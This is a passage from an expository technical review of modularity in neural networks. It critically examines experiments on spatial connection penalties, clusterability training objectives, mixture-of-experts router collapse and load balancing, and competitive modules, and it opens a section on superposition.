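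The best evidence for separate functions comes from an earlier experiment by Wołczyk, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), described in *Biologically-Inspired Spatial Neural Networks*. They trained one network to classify both MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing, with ten outputs for each. Training adjusted the neurons' positions along with the weights. If the researchers had penalized only connection length, training could have eliminated the penalty by moving all the neurons to the same point, so they added a second penalty for crowding.

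They then divided the later layers between the two tasks, working backward from the outputs. They assigned each neuron to the task whose neurons in the next layer received more of its outgoing weight. To test the division, they disabled the neurons assigned to one task and measured accuracy on the other. The table gives averages over the two tasks and three training runs.

| How the network received the images | Ordinary network: whole / divided | Spatial network: whole / divided |
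|---|---|---|
| Both images, as separate inputs | 92% / 80% | 92% / 92% |
| Both images, added pixel by pixel | 88% / 70% | 89% / 89% |
| One image at a time | 92% / 33% | 92% / 84% |

When the network received both images together, removing the neurons for one task caused no measurable loss of accuracy on the other, and the penalty on long connections had not reduced accuracy before the removal. The tasks were less cleanly separated when the network received one image at a time. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that a network that never performs both tasks at once is more likely to use the same neurons for both. Filan and colleagues' results with a mixture of digits and lines hinted at something similar.

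This only partly meets the standard for clean removal. The penalty on long connections did not apply to the first two hidden layers, and the researchers left those layers intact, so they probably still held information about both tasks. Disabling the ten clothing outputs ensures that the network can no longer label clothing, but training new outputs on the remaining neurons might recover much of that ability.

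The division also depended on knowing which outputs belonged to which task. Wołczyk and colleagues tried spectral clustering and an activation-based method, and both failed completely, in some cases by assigning every output to the same task. The ordinary network's large losses may therefore be partly due to the dividing method, which could have missed a better split.

The experiment also doesn't show that distance was responsible. The ordinary network had no weight penalty, while the spatial network had one that both shrinks weights and favors short connections. A control network with a plain L1 penalty on the same layers would separate the two effects. This control would be useful because Clune and colleagues got similar modularity when they penalized the number of connections and ignored their length.

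## What happens when clusterability is made a training objective?

A penalty on long connections encourages modules only indirectly. Two research teams have instead added a measure of clusterability to the loss. The simpler of their methods can confine nearly all of a layer's squared weight to separate groups of neurons. So far, though, these groups seem no more specialized than the corresponding groups in an ordinary network.

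### Penalizing an eigenvalue

The n-cut is awkward to use as a penalty because it depends on how the network is divided, and the best division can change abruptly as the weights change. Filan and colleagues avoid choosing a division by penalizing an eigenvalue of the normalized graph Laplacian, the matrix behind spectral clustering. If its eigenvalues in increasing order are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the loss becomes

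total loss = prediction loss + μλ_k,

where k is the desired number of groups and μ sets the strength of the penalty.

Every division into k groups satisfies

n-cut ≥ λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_k,

so a large λ_k rules out a good division. Training needs the converse, that a small λ_k guarantees a good division, and this comes from a theorem called the higher-order Cheeger inequality. It says that a network always contains k non-overlapping groups that each send out at most a certain share of their weight. That share is √λ_k times a factor that depends only on k. The guarantee is loose unless λ_k is very small.

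The four-neuron networks from the n-cut example illustrate the link. In the paired network, λ₂ and the best two-way n-cut are both 0.2. In the hub network, λ₂ is 1 and the best n-cut is about 1.05.

Gradient descent also needs to know how λ_k responds to each weight. If u is the eigenvector for λ_k, then a small increase in the edge weight A_ij changes λ_k at the rate

[(u_i − u_j)² − λ_k(u_i² + u_j²)] / (d₁u₁² + d₂u₂² + … + d_Nu_N²).

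The eigenvector u changes too, but a small change in it has no first-order effect on λ_k, so the formula can treat u as fixed. In the paired network, u is +1 for one pair and −1 for the other. The rate is (0 − 0.4)/4 = −0.1 for a connection within a pair and (4 − 0.4)/4 = 0.9 for a connection between pairs. The penalty therefore weakens connections between pairs and strengthens those within pairs, though much more gently. The formula fails when two eigenvalues are equal, as λ₂ and λ₃ are in the hub network, but this is unlikely with random starting weights.

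The main drawback is the amount of computation. Every weight update changes the eigenvectors, and computing all of them for N neurons takes on the order of N³ operations. For a digit classifier with about 1,800 neurons, that is roughly 6 billion operations, while an ordinary training step on 128 images takes about 0.3 billion. Methods that compute only the first k eigenvectors take fewer operations, but they still process the whole network's graph repeatedly.

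### How much the eigenvalue penalty achieved

Filan and colleagues found that the regularizer lowered the average n-cut of pruned networks from 7.11 to 5.51, while test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. They describe their methods as reducing accuracy only slightly, but the error rate rose by more than half, from 6.6% to 10.4%.

An n-cut of 5.51 over 12 groups also means that about 46% of a typical group's weight leads out of the group, compared with 59% without the regularizer. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* called ordinary trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The regularized networks are less monolithic, but their groups are still too connected to be studied separately.

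Without pruning, the regularized networks had an average n-cut of 8.93, while their shuffles averaged 8.14. Shuffling the weights therefore made the networks easier to divide, which is hard to reconcile with Filan and colleagues' claim that the regularizer increases relative clusterability. The claim could still hold if the n-cuts of unregularized networks were even further above those of their shuffles, but the unregularized digit classifiers in the same study were slightly below theirs.

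This may be because the regularizer made the weights more uneven, which would also lower the n-cuts of the shuffled networks. Like the n-cut, λ_k can fall just because a few tiny groups of neurons separate from the rest of the network.

### Starting from a clusterable network

Filan and colleagues also tried clusterable initialization, an alternative that adds almost no computation. Before training, they assign each neuron to a group and weaken the connections between neurons in different groups. They do this only once and then train with the ordinary loss. This increased clusterability in fully connected networks without reducing accuracy, but it had little effect in convolutional networks.

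The structure probably survives because gradient descent starts from the initial weights and nothing in training requires it to strengthen every weak connection. Pruning could then reinforce the structure, since the weakened connections are more likely to be among the smallest. But the tags are assigned before training, so they can't reflect the parts of the task. The method shows that a network can often learn equally well within a division chosen in advance.

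### Rewarding weight inside fixed groups

Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, proposed an objective that needs no eigenvectors during most of training. They trained each network for one epoch (one pass through the training data), then used spectral clustering to divide the neurons on either side of one layer of weights into groups. They kept those groups for the remaining ten epochs and used an "enmeshment loss" that rewarded the network for having a large share of the layer's weight inside them.

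As written in the paper, the formula sums the signed weights, so positive and negative connections can cancel. For example, if two connections inside groups have weights of 0.9 each and two between groups have weights of 0.8 and −0.8, the weights inside groups sum to 1.8, and so do all the weights together. This gives a perfect score despite the strong connections between groups.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, square the weights, which prevents this. Their clusterability score for a weight matrix is

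C = (sum of squared weights inside modules) / (sum of all squared weights).

If the weights are spread evenly over k modules of equal size, C is 1/k. If no connections run between modules, C is 1. The training procedure is as follows:

1. Optionally train the network with the ordinary loss for a while. This made no difference to the results, so most of the experiments skip it.
2. Divide the neurons on each side of the chosen weight matrix into k blocks of equal size, and pair each input block with an output block. In most experiments k is 4. The blocks simply follow the order of the neurons and never change.
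3. Train on the prediction loss minus μ times C, adding up C over all the chosen matrices. The reported results use μ = 40, although the paper's list of settings gives 20. Golechha and colleagues found similar results for various values.

An arbitrary division works for a network trained from scratch because its neurons are interchangeable at the start, so no division into equal-sized groups is better than another. In a pretrained language model, the neurons already have roles, and an arbitrary division may split up groups that work together. The researchers report that starting from groups found by clustering gave a slightly better score at first, but that the advantage disappeared during training.

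The score is cheap to compute because it only needs the squares of the weights in each matrix. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant doesn't change C, so the network can't improve its score just by shrinking every weight. If S is the sum of all squared weights, a small increase in a weight w changes C at the rate

2w(1 − C)/S if w is inside a module, and −2wC/S if it is between modules.

As C approaches 1, the first rate goes to zero and only the pressure against connections between modules remains. Like an L2 penalty, that pressure tends to leave many tiny connections.

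With μ = 40, clusterability can easily dominate early in training. A ten-class classifier that gives every class the same probability starts with a prediction loss of about 2.3, while raising C from 0.25 to 0.99 lowers the total loss by about 30. Small classifiers can apparently still perform well with this weighting, since Golechha and colleagues reached a clusterability of 0.99 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2024 with performance similar to ordinary training.

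### What a score near 1 leaves out

Squaring the weights makes the modules look more separate than absolute weights would. In the paired network, 10% of the absolute weight runs between the pairs, but C is 0.988. The difference can be larger with more modules, because a greater share of the possible connections lies between them. The table gives the scores that Golechha and colleagues report for Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, before and after two epochs of fine-tuning (further training) with the clusterability loss. The last column estimates the share of absolute weight that would still run between modules if all connections within modules were equally strong and all connections between modules equally weak.

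| Modules | Evenly spread weights | C before fine-tuning | C after fine-tuning | Absolute weight still between modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 | 28% |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 | 39% |

The separation is still a large change from the original model, though only deleting the leftover connections would show how much they matter.

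Golechha and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks form highly enmeshed clusters, based on low scores like those before fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, their clustering algorithm found a division into two clusters with C = 0.6, and divisions into more clusters scored lower. But the published algorithm clusters the input neurons and the output neurons separately and has no step for matching the two sets. If it pairs them at random, C averages 1/k with k clusters, even for a perfectly modular matrix. Scores near 1/k are therefore weak evidence that a network has no good division, although the high n-cuts of ordinary networks also suggest that they have none.

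The objective also covers only the matrices the researcher chooses. The CIFAR-10 network has 271,424 parameters, and the objective applied to a layer of 64 × 64 connections. Each neuron feeding this layer can use information from the whole image, and later layers can combine the outputs of all four modules. Extending a module through several layers would require the blocks to match from one matrix to the next, which the researchers expect to be straightforward.

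### Why the conclusion changed

Golechha and colleagues wrote in a 2024 preprint that the clusters learn "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the CIFAR-10 classes. The first version of their 2025 paper, from February, still presented modular training as an aid to interpretation. In July they revised the paper, changing its title and concluding that the circuits are smaller but the modules are no more specialized than those of ordinary networks. They withdrew the 2024 preprint the day after posting the revision.

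Both papers test modules in two ways. An ON test keeps one module and sets the activations of the others to zero, to see whether that module is sufficient for recognizing a class. An OFF test sets only that module's activations to zero, to see whether it is necessary. In the CIFAR-10 network trained to be modular, one module was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing trucks. Another recognized ships well and also helped with airplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have a pointed front.

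In 2024, Golechha and colleagues showed these results only for networks trained to be modular. In the revised paper, they added a control by dividing an ordinary network into four groups and running the same tests. These groups also specialized in particular classes, so the earlier results, though correct, were not evidence that the clusterability loss had caused the specialization.

The groups in an ordinary network unsurprisingly pass such a test, because with 64 neurons and ten classes, any group of 16 will support some outputs more than others. Accuracy on a single class also doesn't count false positives. If silencing the other modules makes the network label every image "truck", it will get all the trucks right, and the remaining module will look sufficient for trucks even though it can't recognize them. Measuring how often the network labels other images "truck" would reveal this.

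Another reason for caution about the CIFAR-10 results is that the modular network's reported accuracy, more than 95% on every class, probably refers to training images. The network has a single convolutional layer with 16 channels, and even the much deeper VGG networks that Filan and colleagues trained on the same dataset reached only about 90% on test images. If the figure does refer to training images, the modules' apparent specialties may partly reflect memorized examples.

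The revision also adds an experiment on Gemma, a language model with a billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on questions from several branches of chemistry and checked whether different modules handled different branches. They found hardly any specialization with or without the clusterability loss, and the modular model performed worse overall. They suggest that modules specialize only when the relevant features are localized.

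| | 2024 paper | Revised 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Share of weight inside clusters | Share of squared weight inside modules |
| Division | Spectral clustering after one epoch | Arbitrary equal blocks |
| Models | MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers | The same, a transformer for modular addition, GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma |
| Comparison for specialization | None | Ordinary networks divided into groups |
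| Conclusion | Disjoint, specialized and smaller circuits | Smaller circuits, no extra specialization |

### Conflicting results in GPT-2

The evidence from GPT-2 small is hard to use. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text while rewarding clusterability in the input and output matrices of its MLP blocks. They then kept only one of a layer's four modules at a time and counted how many could produce the right answer alone.

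The main text says that for most examples in the modular model, only one or two modules can each solve the example, while for many examples in the ordinary model, three or four can. This would mean that modular training reduced duplication. But an appendix says the same chart counts the modules that fail. If so, three of the four modules can each solve many examples in the modular model, and examples that no single module can solve are more common in the ordinary model.

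The paper's other results favor the reading in the main text. In a separate test on layer 5, the modular GPT-2 could not solve 80% of the examples with any single module, and the ordinary model did much better. That is hard to reconcile with the appendix, which implies that only about 1% of examples in the modular model need more than one module.

Neither reading shows that the modules perform different functions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and information can bypass any MLP block, so the model may succeed on an example in the ON test because the layer hardly matters for that example. If each of the four modules seems sufficient alone, testing the model with all four turned off would show whether they are duplicates or unnecessary.

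### Are the smaller circuits evidence of separation?

To measure circuit size, the researchers repeatedly removed connections that did not help the network recognize a given class, then counted the remaining parameters. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits had on average 61% more parameters than the modular network's, with a range of 33% to 90%. On MNIST, the average difference was about 38%, and for one digit it was only 8%.

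Golechha and colleagues argue that this reduction reflects a reorganization of the circuits, because the loss penalizes too few connections to explain it directly. They count 1,024 connections between modules, or 0.37% of the network. But a 64 × 64 layer with four equal modules has 1,024 connections within modules and 3,072 between them. Both numbers are large compared with the circuits, each of which contains at most about 1% of the network's parameters. Suppressing the connections between modules could therefore account for much of the reduction, even if the rest of each circuit stayed the same.

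Smaller circuits are easier to search, whatever made them smaller. But the measure counts the parameters in each circuit, not the overlap between circuits, so the circuits for all ten classes could be smaller and still depend on the same neurons.

The 2025 paper also argues on theoretical grounds that modular layers are simpler, because dividing a layer into modules exponentially reduces the number of nearly independent directions available for representing features. This holds if every feature has to lie within one module, but the clusterability loss does not require that. For example, a layer in which each input neuron connects only to its own output neuron, with a weight of 1, is perfectly modular and still passes on every direction unchanged.

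### The same calculation in every module

A network can satisfy the clusterability objective without dividing the task between its groups. The earlier two-digit network whose unconnected groups both name both digits has C = 1. If the groups are exact copies, averaging their answers gives the same prediction loss as one group alone, so the network satisfies both parts of the objective. A network whose groups each handle one digit could have the same prediction loss and C, in which case the objective would not favor either network.

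The modules need not be exact copies. Golechha and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, and it solved the task while every component became completely clusterable. Its internal representation of the numbers closely resembled the combination of waves of several frequencies that earlier researchers had found in an ordinary network. Each wave gives some evidence about the whole answer, so placing different frequencies in different modules would produce something like the voting modules that Liu and colleagues found with their penalty on long connections. Golechha and colleagues did not test whether the frequencies were divided this way.

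Adding an L2 penalty would only mildly discourage duplication. Suppose a calculation passes through three layers of weights in a ReLU network without biases. Two copies can each supply half the answer if all their weights are multiplied by about 0.79, since 0.79³ ≈ ½. Together, the copies have 2 × 0.79² ≈ 1.26 times the original's L2 penalty. Keeping the calculation in one module instead of two therefore reduces the penalty by about a fifth, which may be too little to outweigh the benefit of a backup when the network is trained with dropout.

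Limiting each module's input or computing capacity would make training favor a division of labor more strongly. Béna and Goodman's modules specialized when they were too small to recognize both digits, but the four modules in the CIFAR-10 network may each have enough capacity to contribute to all ten classes. Shrinking them until none could handle all ten alone would test whether a capacity limit makes them specialize.

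## Why do learned routers collapse, and how can specialists form?

Routing influences what each group of neurons does more directly than the clusterability loss, which only limits which neurons can connect. A router sends each input to only a few of a network's modules, so different modules train on different inputs and can specialize in them. But routers are prone to module collapse, in which most inputs go to one or two modules and the others learn little.

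### How a slightly better module takes over

In the mixtures of experts that Jacobs and colleagues introduced in 1991, every expert processed every input. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, ran only a few experts at a time, which made it practical to put thousands of them in one language model. Their router works as follows:

1. Multiply the input by a matrix of trainable weights to get a score for each expert, and add some random noise.
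2. Keep the k highest scores and discard the rest.
3. Convert the remaining scores into shares that sum to one.
4. Run only the selected experts and add up their outputs, each multiplied by its share.

An expert that the router doesn't select has no effect on the output, so it learns nothing from that input. If one expert starts out slightly better than the others, the router selects it more often, so it gets more training and improves further, which leads the router to select it even more often. Shazeer and colleagues saw their router settle on the same few experts in this way. Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, call the problem module collapse.

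Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues (2019), in *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation*, illustrate collapse with data points that lie near two different lines. In a simple numerical version, suppose half the points follow y = x, half follow y = 3x, and two modules each compute y = ax. Module 1 starts at a = 2.5 and module 2 at a = −2. Module 1 has the smaller error on both kinds of point, so the router sends every point to it, and training moves its slope to 2, the best compromise. Its squared error is then x² on every point. Module 2 would have squared errors of 9x² and 25x², so the router keeps choosing module 1, although the two modules could fit all the points perfectly if each were trained on a different line.

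At each step, the router correctly identifies the module that currently performs better. To escape collapse, it would have to send data points to the worse module long enough for that module to improve.

Rosenbaum and colleagues routed the last layers of a small image classifier on CIFAR-100, whose classes fall into broader categories. Routers that received the category as an extra input learned best. When the router received only the network's activations, most training methods either collapsed or made little progress, and accuracy stayed about 30% lower. In another design, nearly all the methods collapsed within ten passes through the data, yet the network was about as accurate as an ordinary one, so good accuracy doesn't prove that a router uses its modules.

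A very flexible router can fail in the opposite way, by sending small groups of training examples to different combinations of modules so that each combination fits its own group. On a language task, one of Rosenbaum and colleagues' routed networks learned its training examples almost perfectly but was about 10% less accurate than an ordinary network on new examples.

### Early remedies

Shazeer and colleagues added two penalties to the loss. The first penalizes differences between the experts' total shares over a batch of examples, and the second penalizes differences between the estimated numbers of examples they receive. The first penalty alone doesn't guarantee an equal workload, because an expert with a few examples and large shares can have the same total as one with many examples and small shares.

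They tested the penalties in a language model with 256 experts, four of which processed each word. Without penalties, the busiest expert processed roughly 28% of the words, 17.8 times the average load. The load was about as uneven as if 25 experts had split the work equally and the rest had done nothing. The model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next word, was 39.8. With both penalties, the busiest expert had only 1.14 times the average load, and perplexity fell to 35.6. A balanced model with 32 experts reached 39.7, so collapse had removed nearly all the benefit of the larger model's extra experts.

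Kirsch and colleagues avoided collapse without a penalty by separating the choice of modules from the training of modules:

1. Assign every training example to modules at random.
2. For a small batch of examples, draw a few alternative assignments from the router. Keep whichever assignment scores best on two things combined: how well the modules predict the answer, and how probable the router considers the assignment.
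3. Hold the assignments fixed and take many training steps, which improve the modules on their assigned examples and teach the router to predict the assignments.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Since the first assignments are random, every module gets some training before the router learns to select some modules more often than others. Kirsch and colleagues found that many steps between reassignments were necessary to prevent collapse. In their experiments, collapsed networks also fitted the data worse, so the loss did not favor collapse, and training had failed to find the better solution.

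They tracked two entropies, which measure how spread out a set of probabilities is, from 0 when one option is certain to log M when M options are equally likely. The first is the entropy of the router's choice for a single input, averaged over inputs, and it should be low. The second is the entropy of the average choice over a batch, and it should be high. On a toy problem with two kinds of input and two modules, the first fell to 0 and the second settled near log 2, so the router made confident choices and used both modules about equally. Each module had learned one of the two rules behind the data.

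On a small text dataset, a network that chose one of 15 modules for each word had a perplexity of 229.7, compared with 247.4 for a network with one fixed module. Some modules specialized in recognizable contexts, such as numerals or the beginning of a sentence. On CIFAR-10 images, routing improved accuracy only on the training data, because the router overfitted.

### Balanced use is not specialization

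Later language models use a simpler penalty. For N experts, *Switch Transformers* (2021) gives it as

balancing loss = α × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N),

where f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, P_i is the average probability that the router assigns to expert i, and α sets the strength. The shares f_i come from yes-or-no choices, so gradient descent can't adjust them directly, but it can lower P_i. It pushes hardest on the experts with the most traffic, because the slope of the loss with respect to P_i is αN f_i.

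With four experts and α left out, the loss is 4 × (1 × 1) = 4 if the router sends every token to expert 1 with probability 1. If the experts receive equal shares of the tokens and equal average probabilities, the loss is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. Because of the factor N, uniform use gives a loss of 1 for any number of experts.

The load-balancing loss can fall slightly below 1, its value under uniform use, which *Switch Transformers* describes as the minimum. Suppose a router with two experts sends 60% of tokens to expert 1 with a probability of only 0.51, and the other 40% to expert 2 with certainty. The average probabilities are then 0.306 and 0.694, and the loss is 2 × (0.6 × 0.306 + 0.4 × 0.694) ≈ 0.92. Because the loss can be this low when traffic is uneven, it is worth checking the traffic as well.

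A more serious limitation is that a router also scores 1 if it assigns tokens at random or spreads them over four identical experts. *Independent Modular Networks* (2023) makes the more general point that several modules can encode the same concept even when all of them are in use, and that the usual tests for collapse can't detect this.

Balancing can prevent specialization if it applies to too few tokens at a time. When a small batch contains only computer code, for example, spreading its tokens evenly forces every expert to process code. *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) gives this as a reason to balance over the whole batch, across all the machines used in training. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) reports that whole-batch balancing gave better performance and more concentrated use of experts within subject areas than balancing each machine's small batch separately. Whole-batch balancing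 slowed training by 5.8%, but adding a very weak small-batch penalty reduced the slowdown to 2.6%.

*φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes another option, which replaces the penalty with an adjustable bonus for each expert. Underused experts get a larger bonus to their scores before the router picks the highest, so balancing adds nothing to the loss that could interfere with learning. *Demons in the Detail* found that this approach made routing less concentrated than whole-batch balancing did, but more concentrated than small-batch balancing did. Designers can also restrict each document to a pool of experts.

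Experts' specialties depend on the model and the data. In the small image classifiers of *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026), most experts mainly handled one or two classes, while one or two experts handled many. Specialization is less clear-cut in language models. *RouterInterp* (2026) identified the features that best predict when the router selects each expert, then grouped all these features by similarity into about 50 clusters. In each of the two models examined, a typical expert's features came from about 11 clusters. These features were more alike than a random collection, but deleting a typical expert would probably affect many unrelated topics.

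Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that inputs with similar activations go to similar experts because the router's scores are a linear function of the activations it receives. The division of labor therefore follows whatever similarities the rest of the network has learned to represent, which need not match human categories. In the deeper layers of the five models they studied, even unrelated texts could activate nearly the same experts.

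### How far learned routing falls short of the ideal

In real data nobody knows the correct division into modules. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, therefore built tasks from known rules. In the simplest, the network receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a rule number c, and has to return

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂,

where each rule has its own α and β. Other tasks required the network to apply different rules at different positions in a sequence. There were between 2 and 32 rules, all equally common, and the routed networks had one module for each. Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models of four types:

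- **Monolithic:** one large network that receives all the inputs.
- **Modular:** several modules whose shares depend on the numbers and the rule.
- **Modular with rule-based routing:** the same, except that the shares depend only on the rule.
- **Ideal:** the designers assign each rule to its own module.

Collapse and specialization have separate measures. With R modules, one measure of collapse is 1 − R × (the least-used module's share of use). One measure of specialization is 1 − I/log R, where I is the mutual information between rule and module, or how much knowing the module reduces uncertainty about the rule. Lower is better for both. The table shows both measures for four ways of dividing four rules among four modules.

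| Routing | Collapse | Lack of specialization |
|---|---|---|
| Each rule has its own module | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 1 |
| One module handles two rules and another is unused | 1 | 0.25 |
| One module handles all four rules | 1 | 1 |

The second and third rows show why both measures are necessary. Random routing has neither collapse nor specialization, while a router that wastes a module can still be quite specialized.

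The ideal networks performed best in most comparisons, especially with many rules. The ordinary modular networks usually outperformed the monolithic ones, but often only slightly. With few rules, the monolithic networks sometimes did better. Learned routers partly collapsed and specialized poorly, and both problems grew with the number of rules. Letting the router see only the rule helped a little. Such a router only has to learn which module to use for each rule, but training still often failed to find a good assignment.

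The ideal networks show that these architectures can represent a good division, so the shortfall comes from training. But Mittal and colleagues trained with only the task loss and generic, untuned settings. They suggest load balancing as one possible remedy, though their results don't show how much of the gap it would close.

### Making groups of neurons compete

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, removed the separate router. In their method, which they call sparse competitive modules, the group of neurons with the strongest response to an input processes it. For a layer of 512 neurons, the method works as follows:

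1. Divide the neurons into K modules. With K = 4, each has 128 neurons.
2. Compute each module's activation energy E_k, the square root of the sum of its squared activations.
3. Convert the energies into probabilities, q_k = exp(E_k/τ) / [exp(E₁/τ) + … + exp(E_K/τ)], where τ controls how strongly the largest energy dominates.
4. Apply a top-1 mask, which sets the activations of all but the highest-energy module to zero. The classification loss then trains only that module within the layer.
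5. Add a routing loss, equal to the average entropy of q for single images minus the entropy of the average q over the batch.

The routing loss combines the two entropies that Kirsch and colleagues had tracked. The table gives its value for four modules.

| Routing | Entropy for single images | Entropy of the average | Routing loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image goes to the same module with certainty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
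| All modules are equally likely for every image | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Each image has a certain choice, and use is balanced | 0 | 1.39 | −1.39 |

The loss therefore penalizes both collapse and uncertain routing. It uses no class labels, and any confident, even division of the images minimizes it, including a division by brightness. If the modules come to match classes, this must be because the classification loss favors that division or because similar images already produce similar activations.

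Most of the experiments also let the modules compete for neurons. Rossigneux and Haroun place the neurons on a ring and give each one a degree of membership in every module, which falls with its distance from the module's center. A module can widen during training, but the total width of the modules is fixed. With four modules, this competition raised the mutual information between class and module from 0.409 to 0.638 and left accuracy about the same. The graded membership also blurs the top-1 mask, since a neuron near a boundary belongs partly to two modules.

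The main test used ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and a small network with three fully connected hidden layers, fc1, fc2 and fc3. The table gives the results for four modules in fc2. Rossigneux and Haroun trained the clustered network with the clusterability loss. For the clustered and plain networks, which keep all their neurons active, they counted the block with the highest energy as the selected module.

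| Network | Accuracy | Mutual information between class and module |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58.77% | 0.036 |
| Clustered | 57.67% | 0.049 |
| Sparse competitive modules | 57.84% | 0.649 |

The highest possible mutual information is log 4 ≈ 1.39, which would require each class to use only one module. A value of 0.649 means knowing the module narrows the 100 equally common classes to the equivalent of about 52. A perfect division would narrow them to 25, while the plain network narrows them only to about 96.

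The new method clearly makes the choice of module depend on the class, but it lowers accuracy by about one point. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. However, the comparison favors the new method because its routing loss directly rewards a strong link between images and the highest-energy module, while the training of the other two networks gives the highest-energy block no special role.

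A fairer baseline is a learned router with a load-balancing penalty on the same network. With four modules, this router reached 57.60% accuracy and mutual information of 0.50, close to the results for competition by energy. With 16 modules, its accuracy fell to 51.00%, while accuracy with competition by energy fell only to 56.81%. Competition by energy also worked in two standard image architectures, where accuracy ranged from 0.4 points below the plain versions to 0.8 points above them.

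### Why modules must train alone to work alone

Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a network with the routing loss but left all the modules active. Its energies still became informative about classes, but when they applied the top-1 mask at test time, the selected modules performed poorly.

The modules had learned to depend on each other. Suppose that for a picture of a truck, the highest-energy module adds 4 to the score for "truck" and 5 to the score for "bus", while the other modules together subtract 3 from "bus". With all of them active, "truck" wins 4 to 2. With only the selected module active, "bus" wins 5 to 4. Training would not correct that module's higher score for "bus", because the whole network's answer was already right. If a top-1 mask were applied during training, the same error would raise the loss, and only the selected module could correct it.

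A network trained with one active module also loses accuracy when all its modules are active, though the loss is smaller than in the reverse case. Modules trained separately never learn to combine their outputs. In a network with modules in fc2, activating all four instead of one lowered accuracy from 58.06% to 53.54%. With modules in both fc2 and fc3, accuracy fell from 59.42% to 36.24%.

### Removing the modules

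Mutual information shows which module the network selects for a class, but not whether accuracy on that class depends on the module. To test this, Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module its images used most often. They then ablated each module and compared the drop in accuracy on its own classes with the drop on all other classes. The gap between the two is a form of ablation specificity. All figures are in percentage points and come from one training run per method, with modules in both layers.

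| Layer | Network | Drop on own classes | Drop on other classes | Gap | Classes per module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fc2 | Plain | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 | 8 to 39 |
| fc2 | Clustered | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 | 3 to 69 |
| fc2 | Sparse competitive | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 | 23 to 28 |
| fc3 | Plain | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 | 10 to 45 |
| fc3 | Clustered | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 | 2 to 86 |
| fc3 | Sparse competitive | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 | 23 to 28 |

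In fc2, the gap is nearly the same as in the plain network, despite the large difference in mutual information. As in Golechha and colleagues' control, arbitrary blocks of neurons can look specialized without training for modularity. Here each class is assigned to the block that responds to it most strongly, and removing that block usually does the most damage.

The competitive modules in fc2 have one advantage over the plain blocks, since removing one harms other classes only about half as much. But it also harms the module's own classes less. The gap between harm to a module's own classes and harm to other classes is twice as large in the clustered network, although a single module there accounts for 69 of the 100 classes. Rossigneux and Haroun emphasize that their own modules divide the classes evenly. That is useful, but it is weak evidence of specialization because their loss directly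 rewards even use.

The evidence from fc3 is better. The competitive modules have the largest gap of the three networks, and each of the four has a larger gap than any block in the plain network. Removing the most selective module lowers accuracy by 34.21 points on its own classes and 5.53 points on the other classes. Later layers may suit routing better because their features already correspond more closely to classes. In a separate experiment, routing fc1 instead lowered accuracy from 58.80% to 57.16%, while routing fc3 alone raised it slightly.

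The two measures of specialization also rank the layers differently. In what appears to be the same run, mutual information was 0.615 in fc2 and 0.307 in fc3, but fc3 had the larger ablation gap. A strong link between classes and modules is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of deleting a module.

None of these modules meets the standard for clean removal. If that run's overall accuracy was 59.42%, as the matching experiment suggests, classes still averaged about 37% accuracy without their own fc2 module and 32% without their own fc3 module, compared with 1% for guessing. Some of their images probably use other modules, and other modules may be able to do part of the same job. Other classes lose 9 to 11 points, which suggests that some of their images use the deleted module too, since under a strict top-1 mask, deleting a module could affect only the images that use it.

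## Does superposition rule out separable modules?

Superposition rules out some clean removals but not all. Most modules in earlier sections were groups of neurons, but a function can also occupy directions in activation space that involve every neuron in a layer. Whether two such functions can be separated depends on how many features share the layer's dimensions and how much computation the two functions have in common.

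### Why features share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in a very small network. A feature here is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a picture, that the network represents as a direction. The network receives n features, compresses them into a smaller number m of activations, and tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

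Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. The training loss sums I_i(x_i − x′_i)² over all features and examples, where I_i is the importance of feature i. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a high S makes the features sparse (rarely active).

A network with one activation for two equally important features shows why sparsity matters. It could store feature 1 and always output the average for feature 2, or it could store both in opposite directions, with h = x₁ − x₂. If only feature 1 is active, h is positive, so the network recovers x₁ exactly. The false reading for feature 2 is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The network makes errors only when both features are active, which is rare when features are sparse.

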